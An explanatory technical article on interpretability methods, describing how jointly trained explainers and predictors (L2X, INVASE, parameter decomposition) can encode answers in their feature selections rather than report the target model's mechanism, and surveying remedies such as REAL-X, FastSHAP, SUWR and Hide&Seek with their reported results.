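# Risks of jointly training an explainer and the explanation it scores

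## What is trained together and what can go wrong

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Some of their methods use a second network, the *explainer*, to explain the first, the *target model*. The target model is already trained, and its weights are fixed. The explainer takes an input, or the target model's internal activity on that input, and scores each part in a list. The parts can be pixels of an image, words of a text, or pieces of the target model's own weights. A high score marks a part as important for the target model's output on that input.

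Several of these methods train the explainer together with either the parts or another network that grades its scores. This is called *joint training*. It can let the explainer do well in training without explaining anything. The explainer takes over some of the computation, and its scores stop describing what the target model does.

Importance scores usually define importance by removal. If researchers remove a part and the output stays the same, the part did not matter on that input. Removing a part, wholly or partly, is called *ablation*. In practice, researchers multiply each part by a number between 0 and 1, and the list of these numbers is called a *mask*. An entry of 1 leaves its part unchanged, 0 deletes it, and 0.3 keeps it at 30% of its strength.

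Researchers can do this without an explainer, by working through the ablations separately for each input, but it is slow. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes why. Perturbation methods rerun the target model for every altered copy of the input. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that fit a small linear model around each input, have to try many subsets of features each time. With an *amortised explanation*, researchers first train one explainer on many inputs. Each new explanation then takes a single pass through the explainer, so the time per explanation is constant (*Efficient XAI Techniques*, 2023).

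How many images an explainer must process before it saves time overall depends on the method it replaces. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that training the explainer for ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The explainer offsets that time after roughly 1,200 images when compared with the slowest of three rival methods, and after about 19,000 when compared with the fastest.

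*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) also warns that amortised explainers can produce inaccurate scores and therefore misleading explanations. A researcher can measure this prediction error by running the slow method on a sample of inputs. Joint training allows a different failure, in which the scores are exactly right about which parts the masked output needs, but those parts have nothing to do with the target model.

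### The objective

Most of these methods minimise some version of the same loss. Write f(x) for the target model's output on an input x, and g(x) for the explainer's scores, which depend on the explainer's weights φ. Write F(x, m) for the output that the parts produce under a mask m. The parts, or the network that grades them, have adjustable numbers of their own, θ. Then the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, D\big(f(x),\, F_\theta(x, m)\big) \;+\; \lambda\, R\big(g_\phi(x)\big) \Big]$$

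where in the simplest case the mask m is just the list of scores g(x). The symbol E stands for the average over inputs. D measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by their squared difference, and this first term is the *reconstruction loss*. R grows with the scores; it may be their sum, or a count of those above zero. The constant λ sets how much a high score costs.

Both terms are necessary. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that with reconstruction alone, the explainer could reach the optimum by giving every part a score of 1 on every input. The output would then be complete, but the scores would be useless.

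Methods that explain a prediction by selecting input features fit the same form. The explainer is called the *selector*, the parts are the features, and θ belongs to a *predictor* that has to give the answer from the selected features alone. Jethani and colleagues maximize the expected log-probability of the correct answer given the masked input, minus λ times the size of the selection. The first term may compare against the true label instead of a target model's output, but the structure is the same.

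The weights θ appear only in the reconstruction term, so gradient descent changes the parts in whatever way brings the masked output closer to f(x). The weights φ appear in both terms. The penalty pushes the scores down, and the reconstruction term pushes them towards any mask under which the output matches f(x). Neither term measures how the target model computes f(x) from x.

Some methods differ slightly from this picture. In the 2025 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which splits weight matrices into simpler ones, the explainer computes each score from the part's own input vector, so the penalty also affects the parts. Another loss term trains the parts to sum to the original weights, and the explainer has no influence on it. The mask is a random number between the score and 1, rather than the score itself.

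### Three ways to arrange the training

The most cautious arrangement trains only the explainer and keeps θ out of the optimisation. It uses existing parts, such as pixels or neurons, and scores each explanation by running the target model itself on the masked version. Jethani and colleagues describe two early methods of this sort and object that a classifier trained on whole images has not been trained on images with most of their pixels blanked out. Its output on such images may mean very little.

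Fixing the parts prevents them from changing to suit the explainer, but the mask can still cause problems. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post about pruning networks down to small circuits, cites earlier findings that similar masking techniques reach good performance on vision tasks even on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the performance must come from the choice of mask.

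A second option is to train a new grader first and then the explainer. The grader trains on inputs with random features missing, so it learns to handle masked inputs. Random masks carry no information about the input, so the grader cannot learn a code from them. Jethani and colleagues propose a similar method and found that it works about as well when the two networks train at the same time, provided the grader still learns only from random masks. The order of training therefore seems to matter less than which masks the grader learns from.

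In joint training, the grader or the parts learn from the explainer's own masks. The feature-selection methods L2X and INVASE train a selector and a predictor this way, on a single objective. Parameter decomposition splits a target model's weights into many simple parts and trains them together with the network that predicts their importance. Goodfire, the company that developed the latest version, states this in its plain-language *Paper Summary*.

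Speed is a reason to accept the risk of joint training only when the parts are unknown. Otherwise it is mostly a reason to have an explainer at all, since an explainer trained after its grader is just as fast to use. A researcher who is still searching for the parts needs a score for each candidate on each training input at every step, while the candidates keep changing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey judged it intractable to measure these scores directly, so they trained a function to predict them.

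The better argument for joint training is that nobody has to know the right parts in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model) and whole layers often fail to match individual computations. There are also infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. On this view, a good way is one in which each input needs only a few of the parts. But we can't tell which parts an input needs until we have the parts. Learning the parts and which inputs need them at the same time is a natural way around this problem, and I don't see another in this literature that takes as little compute.

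### Reporting and routing

An explainer is *reporting* when its scores indicate which parts the target model uses on an input. It is *routing* when the scores themselves carry or perform computation, so the output depends on what the explainer selects. A real explainer may do some of both.

The smallest example has a target model f(x) = x and only two inputs, +1 and −1. Suppose training produces two parts, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. The explainer switches on the first part when x is +1 and the second when x is −1, so the masked output is correct on both inputs with one active part each time. But neither part depends on x, so if someone freezes the explainer's choice and changes the input, the output does not change. Only the explainer depends on x. It has in effect computed the function and used the parts as two labels for the answer.

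Now suppose the target model actually computes x with two units, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values. A decomposition into those two units would also have one active part per input, and a correct explainer would give the same scores as before.

| Parts | Scores at x = +1 | Scores at x = −1 | Masked output | Output with both parts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always +1; always −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | correct | 0 on both inputs |
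| max(x, 0); min(x, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | correct | correct |

The upper row shows routing and the lower row shows reporting. Both have zero reconstruction loss, and both have the same penalty because their scores are identical, so no threshold on the loss or on the sparsity of the scores can distinguish them. They differ only under a mask that the explainer did not select, such as the one in the last column, and the simplest form of the objective includes no such mask.

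Gradient descent can easily reach the upper row. For example, the two parts could be adjustable constants that start at 0.1 and −0.1, with the explainer dividing a total weight of 1 between them, equally at first. The output then starts at 0 for both inputs. This is too low when x is +1, so the explainer learns to shift weight to the larger constant for that input. It is too high when x is −1, so the explainer learns to shift weight to the smaller one. After that, most corrections to the larger constant come from x = +1 and push it up, while most corrections to the smaller constant come from x = −1 and push it down. As the gap between the constants widens, switching between them improves the output more. Jethani and colleagues describe the same mutual adjustment between selectors and predictors. In one of their tests, it let a predictor identify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a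 single selected pixel.

Requiring the parts to add up to the target model is not enough to catch this failure. The two constants alone would not meet the requirement, because they add up to 0 rather than x, but adding a third part that outputs x and has a score of 0 on every input corrects the sum. The masked output is still right and each input still has one active part, yet the real mechanism is scored as unimportant.

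The trick can be extended to a whole training set. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues describes a hypothetical decomposition with one made-up part for every training input. Each part scores 1 on its own input, where it gives the right output, and 0 on all others. One last part, which is never active, makes up the difference from the original weights. This decomposition gives perfect reconstruction on all the training data and can be built without looking inside the target model, but it is a lookup table and would fail on new inputs. The paper calls good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for having found the target model's mechanisms.

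Sparse scores do not stop the explainer from passing information through its choice of parts. Even if it may switch on only one part out of C, that choice carries up to log₂ C bits. With two parts that is one bit, which is enough to specify x in the example. With 1,024 parts it is ten bits, enough to pick out any of a thousand answers, and the penalty is no higher because it counts only the active parts. Sparsity can even favour the wrong solution. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introductory post on the method, gives an invented case in which the true decomposition needs two active parts per input and a routed one needs only one, so the routed one gets the lower penalty.

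Besides routing, memorisation can also produce the right output from the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates one layer of a target model, without a separate explainer. The target takes the absolute value of each input number. When one particular data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder formed a feature that responded to that point and reproduced it whole, although the target treats the point like any other. This required both the repetition and a penalty on active features, which favours memorisation because a memorised point needs fewer active features. Olah calls the result preliminary, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related one for transcoders that span several layers. In a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit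 is known, these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same behaviour.

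## Selectors that encode the prediction in their choice of input features

Routing is easiest to see in feature selectors because their parts are the input features themselves, so training can change only which features are selected and the predictor that reads them. Two methods set the pattern for later selectors. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which selects the same number of features for every input. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary between inputs.

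### How L2X and INVASE choose features

L2X looks for the k features that carry the most information about the target model's output, where k is a number the user chooses. Chen and colleagues define this through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of each output given every possible subset of features, which is intractable, so they train a predictor to approximate these probabilities. Training increases the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the output, which is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information.

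One training step runs as follows:

1. The selector receives the whole input and gives every feature a score.
2. L2X turns the scores into a mask. Picking the top k outright would block gradient descent, since a small change in a score would usually leave the mask unchanged. L2X instead adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, a function that produces positive numbers summing to 1. The settings make nearly all of the total fall on one feature. L2X repeats this k times with fresh noise and keeps, for each feature, the largest of its k numbers. The mask is then close to a list of zeros with at most k ones, but it still changes smoothly with the scores.
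3. The predictor receives the input multiplied by the mask, so dropped features arrive as values near zero.
4. Both networks take a gradient step on the same objective:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log q_\theta\big(y \mid x \odot s\big)\Big]$$

Here p(y | x) is the target model's output, q is the predictor with weights θ, and s is the mask made from the scores of the selector with weights φ. The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication. There is no penalty term because k already limits the selection. After training, the explanation for an input is the k features with the highest scores.

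INVASE gives each feature its own probability of selection and flips a weighted coin for each one, which produces a mask of exact zeros and ones. The predictor sees the masked input. It also receives the mask itself as a second input, according to the formulas in a 2021 literature survey, *INVASE* (2021). A third network, the baseline b, sees all the features. The predictor and the baseline both train on the true labels in the ordinary way, and the selector minimises

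$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x_s, s) \;+\; \log b(y\mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert s\rVert_0\Big]$$

where x with the subscript s is the masked input and the last term counts the selected features. Gradients cannot pass through a coin flip, so INVASE borrows a technique from reinforcement learning. It draws a mask, computes this loss, and makes masks with a low loss more probable and masks with a high loss less so. The baseline's term does not depend on the mask. Its main job is to make these updates less noisy, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes in its catalogue of such methods.

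In both L2X and INVASE, the selector takes the entire input, and the predictor can infer which features the selector chose. INVASE gives the predictor this information directly. In L2X, a zero shows that a feature was not selected, because a continuous feature is otherwise almost never exactly zero.

### Sending the label through a position

Suppose an input has ten features, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. The label is 1 if an odd number of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only one or two of those three features doesn't help predict the label, so a faithful explanation has to select all three.

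A selector and predictor trained together need only one selected feature to predict the label. The selector reads all ten features, works out the label, and selects feature 8 when the label is 1 and feature 9 when it is 0. The predictor then gets the label right every time by checking which feature was selected. It ignores the feature's value, so flipping that value from 0 to 1 while holding the selection fixed would not change the answer. Anyone reading the explanations would conclude that features 8 and 9 drive the output, though their values have no effect on it.

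Choosing one feature out of ten can carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, more than the 1 bit needed for a binary label. A sparsity penalty favors this kind of encoding, because the selector can signal label 0 by selecting nothing and label 1 by selecting any one feature. If the two labels are equally common, the selector uses half a feature on average, compared with three for the solution that doesn't encode the label in its selection.

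Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the input has D features and fully determines the label, which is one of K classes, with K no larger than D. Suppose also that the selector makes an independent random choice for each feature, the predictor can distinguish a masked feature from any real value, and the penalty rises with the number of selected features. Then, if the selector and predictor maximise the joint objective, the selector will select at most one feature on any input.

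The proof relies on the number of masks that select at most one feature. One mask selects nothing and D masks select a single feature, so there are D + 1 masks, enough to give each class its own. A predictor that can infer the class from the mask fits the labels perfectly. Selecting more features cannot improve the fit, and it increases the penalty.

The proof needs a selector flexible enough to classify the input on its own, and it describes the optimum of the objective, which gradient descent may not reach. It also requires that the input fully determine the label, but this requirement is less important. When labels are noisy, the predictor should output class probabilities instead of a single class, and Jethani and colleagues show that masks can encode those too. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, so there are 785 masks with at most one pixel and 307,721 with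 at most two. Masks of at most two pixels can therefore encode more than 300,000 different sets of class probabilities.

### Omitting the feature that decides which others matter

Joint training can also hide a feature from the explanation while the predictor uses the others. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. The level of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, determines which test is informative. If the level is abnormal, the informative test is heart imaging; if it is normal, it is perhaps a chest X-ray. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant test and select only that test as input to the predictor. The predictor then applies the rule that matches the selected test. As a result, troponin never appears in an explanation, even though it matters for every patient.

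They prove that this solution scores better on the joint objective whenever the data have a tree structure in which each branch ends in a different set of features. Leaving out a feature that only decides between branches does not reduce accuracy, and it lowers the penalty by λ on every input.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, show that the branches need not use different features. Their cases involve a "switch feature", which matters only by which side of a threshold it falls on. In one, an ice cream shop makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector and predictor can use a blank temperature to mean "warm". The selector then shows the temperature on cold days and blanks it on warm ones, and the predictor performs just as well. They prove that such a pair can drop the switch feature on at least as many inputs as fall on the more common side of the threshold,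 which is half of them when the split is even.

The problem also occurs outside methods built for feature selection. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes "combinatorial shortcuts" in attention layers, whose weights act as a soft mask on the input. Later layers can learn to predict the label from the pattern of the weights. The paper partly remedies this by reweighting the training examples so that masks and labels become unrelated.

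### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues break the same link by changing what the predictor learns from. They first built an evaluator, EVAL-X, to grade the selections of other methods. During its training, a fair coin decides separately for each feature whether to keep or mask it. The coins have no connection with the input or the label, so the positions of the gaps say nothing about the label. If R is the set of visible features and r is the random mask that left them visible, then

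$$p(y \mid x_R,\, r) \;=\; p(y \mid x_R)$$

An optimal EVAL-X outputs the true probability of each label given the visible values. In the ten-feature example, it would receive masks that show only feature 8 equally often with label 1 and label 0, so it would output 50% for such a mask, and the selector's code would score no better than chance.

The evaluator must not train on the selector's own masks. ROAR, an earlier test, trains a new model on the masked inputs that an explanation method produces. This solves the problem that ordinary models have never seen masked inputs, but Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can also learn how the masks encode the prediction.

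REAL-X uses the evaluator to train the selector. At each step it draws two masks for every example, one that includes each feature with probability 1/2 and one sampled from the selector. It trains the predictor only on the first mask. It trains the selector to maximize the predictor's performance on the second, minus λ for each selected feature. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot adapt to a code in them, and the selector would gain nothing by using one.

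In the ten-feature example, a well-trained predictor outputs 50% unless it sees all three relevant features, which make it certain. Showing all three raises the log-probability of the label by log 2, about 0.69, and adds a penalty of 3λ. The selector therefore picks exactly those three features if λ is below about 0.23, and none if λ is higher. Under joint training, a selector that encodes the prediction with the smallest possible penalty scores better than one that picks the three relevant features, for every positive λ.

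Training the predictor to completion before the selector changes little. Jethani and colleagues compared this two-stage schedule with training both networks at once, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On three synthetic datasets, the AUROCs computed with EVAL-X were 0.778, 0.801 and 0.872 for selections from the two-stage schedule, and 0.774, 0.804 and 0.873 for selections from joint training.

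The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the predictor has learned the right answer for every subset of features. When a fair coin flip decides whether each pixel in a 784-pixel image is kept, nearly every mask leaves between 340 and 440 pixels visible. A useful explanation might show only twenty, so the predictor has to extrapolate to the sparse masks that matter most.

Jethani and colleagues could check how well EVAL-X performs on small inputs, though the same check is not possible for images. Their synthetic data have 11 features, and they trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X's AUROC was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate models, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

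### The 2021 experiments

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control called BASE-X. BASE-X uses the same gradient method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly, so any difference between their results comes from REAL-X's random masks.

The synthetic data consist of 11 independent, normally distributed features and a binary label. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two groups of other features sets the label's probability, so the eleventh feature is important on every input and a correct explainer would always select it. The three datasets use different pairs of groups, and each has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

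On the digit images, a model that saw the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that model's.

| Method | Switch feature selected (three datasets) | Digit accuracy, own predictor | Digit accuracy, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
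| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

On the synthetic data, the joint methods often dropped the switch feature, though less consistently than the theory predicts for a perfect optimum. Jethani and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and, in L2X, to a k large enough to leave room for the feature. On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.782 for REAL-X, so a user looking only at predictive performance would have preferred the wrong method. When evaluated with EVAL-X, INVASE scored 0.740 and REAL-X 0.774. However, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections on that dataset were irrelevant features, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

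On the digit task, L2X encoded its prediction in the choice of a single pixel. EVAL-X gets 11.4% accuracy from the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none. INVASE seems to have failed differently, by selecting nearly the same pixels for every digit.

The digit comparison has two weaknesses. First, choosing the sparsest setting that keeps accuracy high favours the solutions that compress best, which pushes the joint methods towards encoding the prediction in their selections. L2X might have scored better with more pixels. Second, an input with a single visible pixel is far from anything EVAL-X was trained on, so part of the drop could be due to poor extrapolation. Poor extrapolation cannot explain the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X, however, unless their selections differ greatly in size.

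REAL-X's score also drops, from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X. The two models have the same training objective, so a selection that is informative in itself should score about the same on both. The most likely reason for the gap is that the selector learned to exploit errors particular to its own predictor. Preventing the selector from encoding the prediction in its choice of features does not prevent this.

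The medical test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The methods selected blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Every method's own predictor reached at least 73% accuracy, compared with 78% for a model given the full image. On EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, all barely better than chance, while REAL-X scored clearly higher.

Two radiologists then ranked the four selections for each of 50 test X-rays by whether the visible areas were enough to diagnose the condition. The selections were shown in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X came first almost every time. Its selections lay around the margins of the heart, where a doctor would look. The ranking shows that a human could use the selected areas. It is weaker evidence about what the predictor used, since a predictor could ignore an area even if it looks sensible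 to a doctor.

### Later replications

Two later studies support the finding about switch features. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, ran a version of the same benchmark. On the first two switch datasets, L2X selected the switch feature 56.5% and 51.0% of the time and INVASE 56% and 40.7%, while REAL-X selected it every time. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 20 runs per dataset and got about 58% for L2X, 51% for INVASE and 100% for REAL-X. INVASE's figure is very close to the 50% that their theory gives for an even split. When they manually added the switch feature to INVASE's selections, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%, so the switch feature was almost the only relevant feature INVASE had missed.

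REAL-X has been less successful at selecting relevant features and predicting accurately. In the test by Oosterhuis and colleagues, 41.9% of its selections on the first switch dataset were irrelevant. On images of digits and clothing, it was less accurate than a method that selects the same pixels in every image. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect overfitting and think the random masks hinder learning.

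Ellinson and colleagues tested the methods on correlated features, using the records of 30,000 credit card holders with artificial labels and age as the switch. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of relevant features that were selected with the share of selected features that were relevant. REAL-X scored 62, 66 and 52 out of 100 on the three switch tasks. INVASE, despite its known flaw, did better on two of them, scoring 57, 74 and 62. REAL-X's remedy removes one specific error, but on realistic data the predictor's difficulty with arbitrary subsets of features can lower the score more than that error did.

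Their own method, Hide&Seek, goes back to joint training but replaces each dropped feature with a random value from that feature's distribution in the data, instead of leaving a blank. This makes it hard for the predictor to detect which features the selector dropped. Hide&Seek found the switch feature in 100% of cases in the median run, and in more than 99.4% on average even when the features were strongly correlated. On the credit card data it scored 74, 81 and 71. It trains in about five seconds on the synthetic data, compared with over a minute for REAL-X.

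Even when the mask is hidden from the predictor, the selector can still pass on information about the label through the values it keeps, instead of through the positions it masks. Suppose a feature is a fair coin flip with no relation to a balanced binary label. The selector keeps the feature when it matches the label and otherwise has it replaced with a random value. The value that reaches the predictor then matches the label 75% of the time, because the selector keeps a matching value in half of all cases and the random replacement matches by chance in half of the rest. The predictor cannot tell which values are original, but it can still learn to rely on this feature.

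### Selecting the evidence to fit the answer

REAL-X remains open to a related problem because its selector still reads the whole input before choosing which features to show. This explains why researchers disagree about whether it leaks information. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leaking, by which they mean that the predictor cannot decode information from which features are hidden. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks, because they require the choice of features to depend only on the values it reveals.

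The two standards differ in a simple example. Suppose the features are two fair coin flips, and the label is 1 only if both come up 1. A single 0 determines the label, so someone who can see both features can always show a 0 if there is one. Someone who has to uncover them one at a time will sometimes uncover a 1 first and have to uncover the other.

| How the features are chosen | Average number shown, with every answer correct |
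|---|---|
| One at a time, without looking ahead | 1.5 |
| By a selector that sees both, for a predictor trained on random masks | 1.25 |
| By a selector and predictor with a joint code | 0.25 |

The middle row shows the best result REAL-X could achieve with a small penalty. Its predictor correctly uses the feature values it is given. But suppose the selector picks the first feature whenever both are 0. If it shows only that the second feature is 0, its choice also reveals that the first is 1.

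Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for this with five such pairs, ten features in all. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. The problem is small enough to compute the best accuracy any selector could reach without leaking, for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible from their values alone.

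In the two-coin case, the extra information does little harm, since the selected feature does determine the answer. It matters more when the evidence is mixed. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built explanations for film reviews using a classifier's verdict but no information about how the classifier reached it. If the verdict was "positive", they picked the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data. This procedure would pick the same words for any classifier that gave the same verdict.

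EVAL-X should have given these explanations low scores, and it did when they were one word long, with an accuracy of 61.5% against 92.5% for the classifier. With ten words its accuracy was 83.7%, a drop just under the ten per cent that Hsia and colleagues treated as the sign of encoding, and with a hundred words it was 92.4%. These scores are correct by EVAL-X's own standard, because the words do predict the label. But EVAL-X cannot detect that the selector chose the words to support a prediction already made, as it could by picking out the ten kind words that even a mostly hostile review usually contains.

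Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent this encoding with SUWR, a method that reveals features step by step. Each choice may depend only on values already revealed, and SUWR cannot hide a feature once it has revealed it. They prove that the selection carries no information about the hidden features or the label beyond what the visible values provide. On the synthetic benchmark, SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features and always included the switch feature.

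They acknowledge a drawback of this guarantee, which is that the selector must choose the first feature before it can see any of the input. In the two-coin case, a selector that starts with the first feature will sometimes show a 1 followed by a 0, although the 0 alone would have settled the answer. The explanation then includes the first feature only because the selector had already looked at it.

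## Training the scorer first and the explainer second

SUWR avoids encoding by restricting what the selector may look at before it chooses. A more common precaution is to train the network that scores masked inputs first, freeze it, and then train an explainer that can read the whole input. A frozen scorer cannot develop a code together with the explainer. However, the explainer can still learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and some misleading explanations score well even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

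### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use this order of training to predict Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit that comes from game theory. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it appears. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible, and there are d features, then

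$$\phi_i \;=\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

In a simple example, the label is 1 only if two fair coin flips both come up 1. On the input (1, 1), the probability of label 1 is 1/4 when neither coin is visible, 1/2 when one is, and 1 when both are. Each coin adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and 1/2 if it is revealed second, so each has a Shapley value of 3/8. The two values add up to 3/4, the total increase in probability.

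The number of subsets doubles with every feature. FastSHAP's image explanations divide each picture into 196 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so an exact calculation is out of the question. FastSHAP trains two networks instead:

1. The first network is the *surrogate*. It receives inputs with random features masked out and learns to match the target model's output on the full input. A perfect surrogate would give the target model's average output over all inputs that share the visible values.
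2. The researcher freezes the surrogate, whose output for a chosen class y now serves as v.
3. The explainer reads a full input and produces one score per feature for each class.
4. The researcher draws a random subset S and trains the explainer to reduce the squared error

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2$$

The loss penalizes any gap between the sum of the scores of the features in S and the change in the surrogate's output when those features become visible. Jethani and colleagues prove that a flexible enough explainer reaches the exact Shapley values at the minimum of this loss, provided that all its scores add up to the change from showing every feature and that the random subsets follow a particular distribution. In that distribution, the total probability of subsets of size k is proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), so very small and very large subsets are common.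 On a 784-pixel image, about a quarter of the masks would show 20 pixels or fewer, whereas the coin flips that REAL-X uses almost never show fewer than 340.

This procedure masks the surrogate's input at random, never using the explainer's scores, and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while the explainer trains. The explainer can therefore lower its loss only by predicting the surrogate's behaviour better, which prevents the kind of routing found in L2X.

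But the scores describe the surrogate and can misrepresent the target model. Suppose the target model outputs the first of two features, and the second is always an exact copy of the first. The surrogate can give the right output from either one, so both features get the same Shapley value, although the target model never uses the second. Jethani and colleagues choose this deliberately, because they want scores that reflect the information in each feature. The scores are wrong for someone who wants to know which features the target model uses, and more training would not correct them. FastSHAP can also train against the target model itself, with random values in place of the hidden features. The copy then scores zero, but the target model has to process combinations of values that were not in its training data.

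### Accuracy and speed

Jethani and colleagues measured FastSHAP's accuracy on tabular data, where KernelSHAP, a slower method, can run until its values stop changing. On three datasets with between 12 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to get as close to those final values as FastSHAP does in one pass. The fastest competing method needed 200 to 500 evaluations.

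No such reference exists for images. The researchers instead ranked the blocks of each image by score and tracked how often a separate evaluation model still agreed with the target model's prediction, first as they hid the top blocks and then as they revealed them. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Method | Training (minutes) | Explaining 1,000 images (minutes) | Agreement while hiding top blocks (lower is better) | Agreement while revealing top blocks (higher is better) |
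|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 693.57 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 362.03 | 460.10 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

FastSHAP does better than KernelSHAP on one measure and worse on the other. It saves enough time to make up for its extra training after about 720 images. Compared with Grad-CAM, a fast gradient-based method, it would take about two million images to save any time, so the reason to choose FastSHAP over Grad-CAM has to be the quality of its explanations.

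### Filling in the hidden features

FastSHAP and REAL-X both depend on a network that has learned to handle masked inputs. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, found that the way researchers fill the gaps matters a great deal. They treat the selection as a *latent variable*, a quantity that influences the data but that nobody observes. For each input x, the selector assigns a probability to every mask z, and the model's prediction is the average over masks:

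$$p(y\mid x) \;=\; \sum_z p_\phi(z\mid x)\; p_\theta(y\mid x, z)$$

The selector and predictor can then be fitted by maximising the likelihood of the observed labels. Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all maximise a lower bound on such a likelihood. The methods differ in how they draw masks, how they limit the size of the selection, how they fill in the masked features and whether they fix the predictor's weights.

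L2X, INVASE and REAL-X replace hidden features with a constant, usually zero. Senetaire and colleagues use *multiple imputation*, which draws plausible values for the hidden features, ideally given the visible ones, and averages the predictor's output over the draws. The values can come from a generative model or from other images in the dataset.

One of their tests places a handwritten digit next to a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, and asks for the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing is an error. About 10% of the pixels should be enough for the task. When close to that share was selected, a selector and predictor trained jointly with multiple imputation selected fewer wrong pixels than a selector trained against a random-mask predictor with zeros in the gaps, as in REAL-X. The jointly trained pair also did better than FastSHAP.

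REAL-X failed when the researchers filled the gaps with −1. Its selector drew the shape of the digit in both panels, including the one with the clothing. Training the predictor separately on random masks did not prevent this. A random mask almost never looks like a 3, so the training did not teach the predictor to ignore a mask that does. REAL-X's guarantee does not hold for a predictor that such masks can mislead.

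Choosing a better constant does not reliably solve the problem. In theory, the constant should be a value that no real feature takes, so that the predictor can tell which features are missing. But on the synthetic data, performance dropped sharply for constants outside −1 to 1, and on the digit panels, the selections changed completely from one constant to another. On a third task, detecting smiles in photographs, selected pixels outside the mouth area counted as errors. The constant made little difference on this task, and multiple imputation had no clear advantage.

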